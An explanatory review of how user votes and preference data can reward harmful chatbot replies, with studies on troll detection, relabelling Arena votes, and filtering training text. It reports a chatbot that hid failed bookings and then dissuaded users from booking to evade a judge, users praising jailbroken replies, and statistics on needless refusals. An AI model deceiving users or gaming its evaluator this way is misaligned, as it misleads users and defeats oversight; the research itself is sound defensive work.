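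In the therapy and political settings, the judge filtered reasonably well, and the conversations it let through were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output. Although the chatbot trained only on borderline cases that the judge had rated harmless, it could still learn to produce plainly harmful replies, worse than any in those cases. A developer who read the filtered dataset might have found little wrong with it.

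In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtler behaviour. Filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning their choice of destination. This also avoided admitting the error and was harder to detect. The judge's input included the failed tool calls, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deceptive, so a lack of information does not explain the failure.

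Adding safety examples from two public preference datasets did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The examples did improve scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

### Praise for answering harmful requests

The simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers designed them to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* offers some evidence that real users also reward harm. The study searched two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat, for feedback that users wrote in later messages, such as praise or a correction. A developer could turn this written feedback into the same good and bad labels that button votes provide.

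The messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS, many of these messages were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Some users praised a harmful reply to encourage the chatbot to go further.

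If a developer counts this praise as a thumbs-up, the evaluator learns to reward complying with a harmful request. But the study does not report what share of positive feedback came from jailbreaking. It also used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, and the model's labels of positive, negative or no feedback matched human labels only 55.4% of the time on fully annotated conversations.

Training on these labels did not reliably improve chatbots either. The researchers trained the models with KTO, as Williams and Carroll had. With feedback from LMSYS, one model's score on a test of short questions stayed at 6.09, while its score on a harder test fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Another model's score on the short questions rose from 3.09 to 3.88. The researchers did not measure whether the trained chatbots became more harmful.

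### Detecting bad-faith raters

Users who praise a chatbot for breaking its rules may do so repeatedly, so a developer could try to identify them and ignore their votes. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, while Meta was developing BlenderBot 3. They trained a safety classifier on messages that users had labelled safe or unsafe, but the method could equally apply to thumbs votes on replies.

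Ju and colleagues built a benchmark from messages with reliable labels and then simulated dishonest users, whom they called trolls. Each experiment used 200 training messages, about ten from each user. Half the users were honest, and the other half were all the same kind of troll.

To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the messages into groups. They trained a classifier on all but one group, used it to predict the labels in the remaining group, and repeated this until every message had a prediction. They could then remove each label that differed from its prediction, remove every user with too many such labels, or do both.

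The table shows the final classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The scoring gave safe and unsafe messages equal importance.

| What the researchers removed | No trolls | Trolls flip 80% of labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls label mostly at random | Trolls send only subtle abuse and mark it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
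| Suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then examples | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| All false labels, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Removing suspicious users and then suspicious examples from the remaining users worked best or tied for best against every kind of troll except the last. When all the users were honest, it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

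A user's history helps because one disagreement with the classifier is weak evidence of trolling. Suppose trolls disagree with the classifier on 80% of their labels and honest users on 20%. Judging each person by one label would catch 80% of trolls but also reject 20% of honest users. Rejecting only people who disagree on six or more of ten independent labels would catch about 97% of trolls and reject fewer than 1% of honest users. The advantage disappears for people who vote only once or twice.

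Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method that scores each example by

trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g

where f measures how well the example's label matches the classifier's prediction, g is the average match for the user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. If α is 0.5 and a doubtful label has a match of 0.4, its trust score is 0.65 when the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.3 when they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer would keep the first label and remove the second. This method reduced the error rate to 15% against trolls who flipped most labels, and did no damage when every user was honest.

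No method improved on ordinary training against trolls who sent only subtle abuse and marked it safe. Removing suspicious users caught 63% of these mislabelled examples without discarding any good ones, yet the classifier's error rate rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty is that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse, but that does not explain why removing false labels made the classifier worse.

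They also examined real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) were rude or inappropriate. On a sample of 527 messages, methods that considered the user's other messages detected poor ones better than methods that judged each message alone. The researchers did not retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered data, so the effect of filtering on its replies is unknown.

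### Removing raters and removing examples

A developer who removes only the bad examples that a filter finds keeps a troll's other labels, including false ones the filter missed. Removing all of the troll's labels solves that problem but also discards the correct ones. When trolls marked every message safe, removing suspicious users caught 95% of the false labels, but only 48% of the discarded labels were false, because the trolls had been right about every message that really was safe.

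Both approaches have a weakness against jailbreakers. A history of praising harmful replies is better evidence of bad faith than a single vote, which is a reason to remove the person. But someone who sends only harmful requests and approves every answer resembles the trolls that defeated all of Ju and colleagues' methods.

Neither approach would likely catch the votes that OpenAI blamed for the GPT-4o update. Ju and colleagues' method treats a label as suspicious when it differs from the prediction of a model trained on the other labels. If most users like flattery, that model will predict a thumbs-up for a flattering reply, so the method will treat sincere votes for flattery as reliable and the few users who vote against it as trolls.

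The susceptible users in Williams and Carroll's study were a minority, so a filter might detect their votes as unusual. Discarding those votes would remove the reward for manipulating these users, though the researchers did not test this. It would also discard any thumbs-down these users gave after bad advice, so the chatbot would learn how to treat them only from other people's votes.

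## Chatbot Arena votes that favoured unsafe replies, and what relabelling them did

OpenAI has not published the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes it used to train GPT-4o, so outside researchers cannot check which replies received them. They can check the votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena. A visitor types a message, two unnamed chatbots reply side by side, and the visitor votes for the better reply. Each vote can serve directly as preference data.

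LMArena ranks chatbots by the votes and releases samples that developers can use to train reward models. Visitors write their own prompts and decide for themselves which reply is better. If someone asks for something a chatbot should refuse, and only one of the two chatbots refuses, that person may well vote for the other.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena and six other preference datasets. It measured how strongly Arena voters favour unsafe replies, then tested how changing some of the votes affected what a reward model learned.

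### Finding out what voters preferred

A reward model trained on votes can predict them without showing why people voted as they did. Researchers can test reasons they already suspect, such as length or politeness, but will miss any they haven't thought of. Movva and colleagues therefore first identified how paired replies differ, then checked which differences predicted the votes.

They used an OpenAI model to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. For replies A and B, they calculated

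d = e(A) − e(B)

where e is the embedding. Nobody can read a preference off 1,536 numbers, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that rewrites d as a short list of features and then tries to rebuild d from that list. The network had 32 features, and training forced all but about four of them to zero for a typical pair. With so few available, each feature tends to stand for one recognizable difference. A positive value means that reply A has more of it, and a negative value means that reply B does.

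To name a feature, GPT-5 read five pairs of replies with large values for that feature and wrote a short description, such as "refuses user's request". The researchers generated five descriptions per feature, and a smaller model marked which reply in each of 300 other pairs fitted each description better. The researchers kept the description whose marks correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation was not statistically significant. On Arena, this left 22 of the 32 features.

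Finally, they estimated how each feature affected the vote:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the replies, and σ is the function used in the Bradley–Terry model. Refusals are usually short, so without ℓ, voters' preference for longer replies could look like a dislike of refusals.

The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate, which is the chance that A wins when A has more of the feature minus the chance that A wins when B has more of it. If the replies are otherwise evenly matched, a 31-point drop means that the refusal wins about 34.5% of votes and the other reply wins 65.5%, not that the refusal wins 19% of the time instead of 50%.

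### Refusals in Arena and in older datasets

These are some of the features that concern safety or tone. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's older preference dataset, named for "helpful and harmless" chatbots. PKU-SafeRLHF was made for safety research, and Tulu 3 is a data mixture for training open chatbots.

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs with this difference |
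|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Keeps a neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 | 15% |

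Refusing affected the win rate more than any other Arena feature, including headings, lists and bold text, which raised it by 19 points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusal values, they found that voters overwhelmingly chose an unsafe reply over an appropriate refusal.

Many chatbots avoid sexual content by refusing, so the penalty for avoiding it could have been a penalty for refusing. To test this, the researchers removed every pair in which either reply explicitly refused, 8.8% of the data, and the penalty did not change. Voters seem to have wanted the sexual content itself. However, another Arena feature, described as producing explicit content instead of refusing, raised the win rate by only one point. A description based on five examples can be wrong about what a feature covers, and Movva and colleagues advise developers to read the underlying pairs before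 acting on a description.

The estimates for HH-RLHF are also less complete than those for Arena, because the features miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF. On that dataset, the features achieved 30% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting which reply people preferred, compared with 93% on Arena.

### What happens when developers mix the datasets

Developers often train a reward model on several datasets at once. If refusals win 34.5% of comparisons in Arena and 57% in HH-RLHF, they win about 46% in an equal mixture of the two. A model that minimised the Bradley–Terry loss on that mixture would score a refusal 0.17 points below an unsafe reply, so the HH-RLHF data would cancel most of the Arena voters' preference without reversing it. With three HH-RLHF pairs for every Arena pair, refusals would score slightly higher than unsafe replies.

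This calculation assumes that the reward model cannot distinguish the two datasets, but it probably can, because their prompts and chatbots differ. It might then learn to favour refusals in conversations that resemble HH-RLHF and compliance in those that resemble Arena. A developer who tested it only on older prompts would think it was safe.

Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a chatbot unexpectedly, but they did not train a model on mixed data. Their comparison of refusals is also imperfect, because the Arena feature covers refusals in general while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violent and illegal requests. They did measure the same 12 features in five datasets, though none was specifically about harmful requests. One of them, flippant jokes, raised the win rate on Arena and Reddit but lowered it on HH-RLHF.

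### Flipping 1,000 labels

To repair the Arena data, the researchers swapped the labels on the pairs with the strongest refusal values, so that the refusal became the preferred reply. They swapped up to 1,000 labels in a dataset drawn from two releases with about 240,000 votes in total. They then trained reward models on the original and altered data, starting from a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama.

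They tested these models on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). On most questions, the reward model scores four replies to a prompt and passes if it scores the one correct reply highest. Random scoring would pass 25% of the time.

The reward model trained on the original votes passed 8.9% of the safety questions, while the one trained after 1,000 votes were flipped passed 46.2%. The second model's accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

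The score of 8.9% is far below the roughly 25% that a reward model would have scored by chance if it had learned nothing about refusals, so training on the original votes must have made it favour compliance. Changing the labels could correct that directly. Flipping a label shifts the balance further than deleting the example. If refusals lose 80 of 100 comparisons, flipping 40 of those losses gives them 60 wins in 100, while deleting 40 leaves them with 20 wins in 60.

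Even so, 46.2% is a poor score. In 54% of the safety questions, down from 91% before the repair, at least one compliant reply still scored higher than the refusal. If a chatbot had generated those four replies, best-of-n selection would have sent a compliant one in each of those cases. The leading reward models that Malik and colleagues list score between 88% and 97% on safety. One of them, from the developer Skywork, is also based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and scores 93.1%, so model size does not explain the low score.

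Movva and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the repaired reward model, so how a chatbot would behave after training on its scores is unknown. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with results from best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picks the best of several replies. The repaired model would therefore probably choose safer replies when used this way. The benchmark is a less complete guide to reinforcement learning, because a high-scoring reward model can still train a chatbot badly if the two come from different model families.

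Liu (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, leaves the votes unchanged and instead uses sparse autoencoders to correct a reward model's mistaken preferences about harm without retraining it. Liu reports substantially fewer such mistakes.

### How the flips changed the rankings

Votes for unsafe replies also help chatbots climb the Arena ranking. Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the 1,000 flipped labels, using Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. If chatbots A and B have scores E(A) and E(B), the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

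P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E(B) − E(A)) / 400))

A lead of 50 points corresponds to winning 57% of votes, and a lead of 112 points to winning 66%.

Flipping the votes that favoured unsafe replies changed the scores of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The newer models near the top tended to lose the most points, which Movva and colleagues take as a sign that these models refuse less often.

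These shifts are surprisingly large for 1,000 votes. Against evenly matched opponents, a chatbot needs about 70 changed results in every 1,000 of its votes to move 50 points. Many of the 30 chatbots therefore probably had few votes in the sample, and the same correction might move them a different amount on the public leaderboard.

### Why a higher safety score could mean more needless refusals

The 450 safety prompts in RewardBench 2 come from CoCoNot, a collection for testing when chatbots should not comply. Each prompt has one reply that declines the request and three that comply, and the reply that declines is always correct. A reward model that always scored refusals highest would therefore get 100%. The rise to 46.2% may mean that the model learned to recognize dangerous requests, or only that it learned to score refusals higher.

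None of the benchmark's other parts is designed to catch needless refusals. They cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. The original *RewardBench* (2024) would be a better check, because its safety section also tests whether a reward model wrongly favours refusing harmless requests that contain alarming words. Movva and colleagues do not report results on it.

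The researchers calculated embeddings from the replies alone because adding the prompt did not improve predictions of the vote. But whether a refusal is justified depends on the request, and the refusal feature can reflect the request only when the replies reveal it, for instance when the other reply is sexually explicit.

Some of the votes against refusals also look reasonable. Movva and colleagues print four of the pairs with the strongest refusal values. All four users asked for fiction, and none asked for help with a real crime. In one pair, a chatbot refused to continue a story, and the other continued it with a hint of sex with an animal, which many developers would want a chatbot to refuse. In another, the user wanted a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. The reply that voters chose only hints at the cannibalism, and many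 adults would consider the refusal needless.

Other data suggest that people dislike unhelpfulness as well as safety rules. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, declining to give an opinion lowered a reply's win rate by 14 points. Giving a definite opinion lowered it by 8, and discussing religion neutrally raised it by 9. These raters wanted the chatbot to discuss the subject but did not insist that it take their side. On Arena, the refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs, although only 8.8% contained an explicit refusal, so the feature also covers replies that are unhelpful in other ways.

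The 1,000 flipped pairs had the strongest feature values, so they are likely to include the clearest cases. But Movva and colleagues do not say how many of the refusals were justified. At two minutes a pair, one person could read all 1,000 in about 33 hours and restore the votes that should not have been flipped. Without that check, the adjusted ranking may also reward chatbots for refusing too much.

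### Recording the reason for each label

A labelling method can avoid this problem by considering the request as well as the reply. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, tested one in October 2026. A large Llama model answers a fixed list of questions about each prompt and reply, such as what the topic is, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the reply refuses. Eight written rules turn the answers into a verdict. These are the main ones:

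| Request | A refusal counts as | A substantive answer counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic in an educational, historical or fictional setting, with no request for a method | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, with a request for a method or steps | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance |

The verdicts have a fixed order, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The reply with the better verdict becomes the preferred one. If the verdicts are equal, or no rule covers a reply, the pair gets no label. The system stores the answers and the rule it used, so anyone can recompute the label without running the language model again.

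Under these rules, the Arena voter's choice of the plane-crash interview would probably stand, because the request was for fiction and did not ask for a method. The choice of the story about an animal would probably stand too, which shows how crude eight rules can be. But a developer who objected could find the rule responsible and change it, which is harder with a thousand individual votes.

Lyu and Rahmani trained a chatbot, Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, on 465 labelled pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In 373 of the pairs, a helpful answer was preferred to an unjustified refusal. The trained chatbot nevertheless refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, and 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts. Lyu and Rahmani give no figures for the chatbot before training, so it is unclear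 whether the labels reduced needless refusals.

The researchers also compared the rules with an LLM judge, using the same Llama model to judge each reply directly. The judge's labels reversed 93 of the 443 pairs in the comparison. The researchers trained Gemma five times on each set of labels.

| Labels | Refused harmless prompts | Refused toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| From recorded answers and rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |
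| From the LLM judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |

The rules reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 5.1 points (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5), with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. However, the pairs came from a set that the rules had already selected, so the comparison may favour the rules. The researchers identified refusals by typical phrases near the start of a reply, which does not show whether the other replies were helpful or safe.

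A recorded reason can also be wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared the Llama model's answers about 200 prompts with the most common answer from six human raters. The model correctly recognized fiction every time, but in 43 cases it marked users as wanting step-by-step instructions when the raters' most common answer was that they did not. It never made the opposite mistake. Such an error can cause an unjustified refusal to be labelled as justified, so the labels would teach the chatbot to refuse too often.

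For eight of the 200 prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of usable answers. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. A dataset built this way would lose more than a third of such prompts, so the chatbot would have fewer examples where a bad reply could be especially dangerous.

### Learning from a few reliable labels

Lyu and Rahmani's method needs someone to write down what makes a refusal justified. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses a small set of trustworthy labels to estimate how reliable the rest are. It works with ratings of single replies, such as thumbs votes, and allows the error rate to vary from reply to reply.

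For each reply, a small network estimates two error rates: μ, the chance that people would mark the reply bad if it were really good, and ν, the chance that they would mark it good if it were really bad. The system uses these rates to estimate what each unreliable label should have been, then adjusts the rates until the estimated labels match the trustworthy labels on similar replies as closely as possible.

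The reward model trains with a loss that corrects for these errors. If L₁ is the ordinary loss for a reply labelled good and L₀ the loss for one labelled bad, the corrected versions are

loss when marked good = [ (1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀ ] / (1 − μ − ν)

loss when marked bad = [ (1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁ ] / (1 − μ − ν)

If 30% of users wrongly approve a harmful reply (ν = 0.3) and μ = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.17L₁ − 0.17L₀ for each approval and 1.5L₀ − 0.5L₁ for each rejection. With 30% approvals and 70% rejections, the average is L₀, so the reward model learns as if every user had marked the reply bad, provided the estimated rates are right.

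Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and flipping some of the others. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² rose from 0.652 with ordinary training to 0.803 with CleanRM. The best competing method reached 0.771, and a version of CleanRM that assumed one error rate for all replies reached 0.689.

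Unlike Movva and colleagues, they also used their reward models to train chatbots. This table shows safety scores on three tests, where higher is safer.

| Chatbot and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B, best competing method | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
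| Llama 3.1 8B, best competing method | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

Correcting for label errors made both chatbots safer on every test. This is stronger evidence than a reward model's benchmark score, although Pan and colleagues report no test of needless refusals either. Their main comparison also leaves out a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, so it does not show how much the unreliable labels contributed.

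The errors in these experiments were artificial, and Arena votes could be harder to correct. The formulas work only if μ + ν is less than 1, which means a vote for a reply must still be some evidence that it is good. Where voters overwhelmingly choose the unsafe reply, a vote for a reply may be evidence that it is bad. CleanRM would also need adapting to Arena's paired comparisons.

To get clean labels, Pan and colleagues suggest expert checks or asking several people to label the same example. Repeated labelling removes careless mistakes but not a preference that many Arena voters share, so a developer who wants to correct that preference would need experts with a written policy on what to refuse.

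## Removing offensive examples or adding labelled ones

Relabelling, as Movva and colleagues did with the Arena votes, requires someone to decide which reply should have won. Many developers instead delete offensive text before training, which is simpler. Deletion suits a chatbot that learns by imitation, but it can leave an evaluator without the bad examples it needs, as with ADEM.

### Filtering Blenderbot's training text

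Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, tried both deletion and addition between 2019 and 2021, beginning with safety classifiers. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes the data from 2019, which included 8,000 offensive messages and 16,000 further examples that crowdworkers wrote to fool a classifier. A classifier trained only on Wikipedia comments caught none of the offensive messages in a test set of this second kind, presumably because the workers had written them to get past it. After training on similar examples, a classifier reached an F1 score of 67.6 out of 100. F1 is low if a classifier either misses offensive messages or flags harmless ones. The extra training slightly lowered the F1 score on Wikipedia comments, from 83.3 to 78.0.

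In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) then used a safety classifier to filter the Reddit conversations from which Blenderbot learns to talk. One method removed every example in which the classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it. The other removed all posts by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. To limit the cost, they tested both methods on small, 400-million-parameter versions of the chatbot. The table shows how often a classifier flagged the chatbots' replies in Reddit conversations, before and after further training on polite conversations between crowdworkers.

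| Training text | Share of text kept | Replies flagged before polite training | Replies flagged after polite training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 15.9% | – |
| Offensive authors removed | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Offensive examples removed | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

Removing authors discarded more than twice as much text as removing individual offensive examples, and it left the chatbot more offensive until the polite training erased the difference. Xu and colleagues explain that many usually civil people are occasionally abusive but stay within the 12% limit, so their abusive text remains in the data. Neither method made the chatbot noticeably worse at predicting human replies, but people did not rate the safety or engagingness of these filtered chatbots.

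### Teaching a safe reply

Filtering out offensive conversations leaves a chatbot with no examples of how to answer abuse. Blenderbot often copies parts of the user's message, so it may repeat an insult. Xu and colleagues therefore tried keeping the offensive conversations and changing the replies. Wherever the classifier flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a suggestion to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding.

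For the small chatbot, the researchers replaced half of the flagged examples with changes of subject and discarded the rest. The classifier then flagged only 0.05% of the chatbot's replies, but the chatbot changed the subject far too often. Its overlap with human replies in ordinary conversation, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.153 to 0.072. A second stage of polite training, which left out the changes of subject, ended the evasiveness but raised the share of flagged replies to 13.2%, about twice the rate of the filtered chatbots. Mixing changes of subject into the polite training reduced that share to 6.1%, and tripling their weight reduced it to 0.2% with almost no loss of overlap.

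### Collecting attacks on the chatbot

The researchers also paid crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. Each worker held a 14-message conversation and marked every chatbot reply as safe or unsafe. At least three other workers checked the labels. When the instructions told workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing, they got more unsafe replies and wrote fewer unsafe messages themselves.

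The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones.

A safety classifier trained on this data and the earlier collections scored an F1 of 80.8 on held-out attacks, while the best classifier trained without it scored 61.5. The new classifier also took earlier messages in the conversation as input, but a version given only the last message scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from training on the attacks. The test favours the new classifier, because only that classifier had trained on attacks collected in the same way.

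Xu and colleagues then added safety measures to the full-sized Blenderbot and had workers judge its replies in 180 adversarial conversations and its replies to 180 toxic Wikipedia comments. Versions with a classifier changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged a message. To measure engagingness, other workers read a conversation with each of two chatbots and chose the chatbot they would prefer to have a long conversation with.

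| Chatbot | Safe replies under attack | Safe replies to Wikipedia comments | Preferred to original Blenderbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Blenderbot | 55.0% | 67.8% | – |
| DialoGPT | 52.8% | 68.3% | 24% |
| Blenderbot, taught to change the subject | 78.3% | 100.0% | 49% |
| Blenderbot, with ordinary safety classifier | 87.2% | 98.3% | 45% |
| Blenderbot, with classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% | 97.8% | 47% |

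None of the three safer Blenderbots was significantly less engaging than the original. A version that answered offensive messages with one stock apology was significantly less engaging, at 40%, so the choice of safe reply affected how engaging the bot was. The classifier trained on attacks triggered a change of subject in only 0.3% of replies in friendly conversations.

Despite its filtered training data, DialoGPT was no safer than Blenderbot under attack. It is also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The attack-trained classifier also missed some offensive replies. When a worker asked Blenderbot about its least favourite country, the classifier didn't flag Blenderbot's answer that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

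### Filtering with the chatbot's own scorers

Xu and colleagues' classifiers measured only safety. In *LaMDA* (2022), Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues also measured quality when choosing training data for Google's chatbot LaMDA. Crowdworkers rated whether replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and the researchers trained LaMDA to predict those ratings. They then used its predictions to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its original training data, kept about 800,000, and trained LaMDA to write replies like them.

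If one in every thousand turns the safety scorer kept were offensive, the new training set would contain 800 offensive turns as examples to imitate. Filtering for quality alone would not protect against witty insults, which may well be sensible, specific and interesting.

### What word lists and toxicity detectors miss

Blocking a list of words is easier than training a classifier, but Xu and colleagues point out that a chatbot can still write an unsafe reply using only permitted words. In their measurements on Reddit conversations, a word list flagged 0.1% of DialoGPT's replies, while a trained classifier flagged 21.4%.

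Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, also found toxic text in training data. They scored two collections of about 8 million web pages each with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, and counted a page as toxic if its estimated probability of toxicity was at least 50%. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training text with a blocklist of subreddits and offensive words, but about 340,000 pages (4.3%) were still toxic. In OpenWebText, an open copy of that collection, 2.1% of pages were toxic. At least 40,000 pages in GPT-2's training text had been shared on a subreddit that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 on one called WhiteRights that it banned.

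The researchers also compared ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. One method blocked it from writing any word on a list of slurs and profanity. Another continued its training on pages selected to be non-toxic. The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the researchers recorded how often at least one was toxic.

| Version of GPT-2 | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 88% |
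| Listed words forbidden | 43% | 81% |
| Further trained on non-toxic pages | 23% | 59% |
| Further trained on toxic pages | 77% | 96% |

For best-of-n selection, these figures show how often at least one of an evaluator's 25 candidates would be toxic. Forbidding words barely changed this rate for harmless prompts, while curated training halved it. After a toxic prompt, the curated model still produced at least one toxic candidate more than half the time, so the evaluator would still need to detect it.

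A more capable detector can also miss a reply that is offensive only because of the message it answers. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected about 11,500 replies that seem harmless alone, of which 5,181 are unsafe in context. In one example, a user asks whether suicide is the only way out, and the chatbot calls it a good option. The researchers averaged the F1 scores for safe and unsafe replies.

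| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.8 |
| Perspective API, reply only | 40.8 |
| Perspective API, with context | 58.3 |
| Classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 66.5 |
| Detoxify, a public toxicity detector, with context | 59.3 |
| Detoxify, further trained on these examples | 79.9 |
| General language model, trained on these examples | 85.7 |

The researchers had excluded replies that were offensive by themselves, so a detector that read only the reply was bound to do badly. Still, filtering replies one at a time will leave most of this material in the dataset. Labelled examples of the right kind helped a great deal. Sun and colleagues also found that a model previously trained on openly toxic text learned these subtler cases less well than one without that training. Having many offensive examples is therefore not enough if they train the model to detect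 the wrong thing.

### A metric trained on polite conversations

Builders of trained metrics often avoid the filtering problem by starting with polite conversations. In *DEAM*, Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) built a metric that scores the coherence of a whole conversation. To make incoherent examples, they converted real conversations into graphs of their meaning, altered the graphs, and turned them back into text. The alterations added contradictions, swapped pronouns, inserted irrelevant details, and removed questions or detail to make a speaker seem less engaged. They then trained a language model to tell the real conversations from the altered ones.

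The real conversations came from TopicalChat and PersonaChat, whose participants were told to avoid profanity and inappropriate remarks. Ghazarian and colleagues relied on this to keep their data inoffensive, but conceded that the chance of generating something objectionable was "not zero". For example, adding a contradiction can turn a remark about liking one's neighbours into one about hating them.

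An occasional accident of this kind might even be useful for the metric, because every altered conversation counts as a bad example. The larger problem is that, as in MAUDE's training data, neither the good examples nor the bad ones include conversations that are both coherent and hateful.

Ghazarian and colleagues tested how well DEAM works when its training data lacks a particular fault, though they did not test it on offensive conversations. When they left out the examples with reduced engagement, DEAM's Spearman correlation with human ratings of coherence on one dataset fell from 0.47 to 0.34. Leaving out the examples with irrelevant details instead reduced it to 0.35. Metrics trained on cruder faults, such as shuffled messages, did little better than guessing on DEAM's subtler ones. These results suggest that dialogue evaluators do not reliably generalize from one kind of bad reply to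 another.

### Why deletion affects an evaluator differently

The training loss for preference data explains the problem. For each pair, the push that lowers the rejected reply's score, R(x, y⁻), is proportional to

σ( R(x, y⁻) − R(x, y⁺) )

If the rejected reply in a training pair is an insult that the evaluator currently scores 2 points above the polite reply, the correction has a weight of 0.88. If the evaluator already scores the insult 2 points below the polite reply, the weight is 0.12. The strongest corrections therefore come from the insults that the evaluator most overrates, and a filter that removes every pair containing an insult removes all of those corrections.

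Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 pairs of one offensive and one inoffensive reply, and raters preferred the offensive reply in 300. An evaluator that was trained on all the pairs and treated them alike would score inoffensive replies about 0.85 points higher than offensive ones (the natural logarithm of 700/300). If a developer deletes all 1,000 pairs, the data no longer determines this difference. If the developer deletes only the 300, the remaining 700 all teach the evaluator to score offensive replies lower. A filter for an evaluator's training data should therefore consider which reply raters preferred, whereas a filter for text that a chatbot will imitate only needs to consider whether the text is offensive.

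Filtering can also affect an evaluator before anyone collects preference data, because most modern reward models start from a language model trained on web text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained language models on differently filtered versions of such text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered versions generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity.

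*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models trained with different amounts of toxic text. Those trained with more of it were better at classifying toxic content, and their internal representation of toxicity was more separate from other features. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but standard methods for reducing toxicity worked better on them. Too much toxic text, however, could make the models harder to steer.

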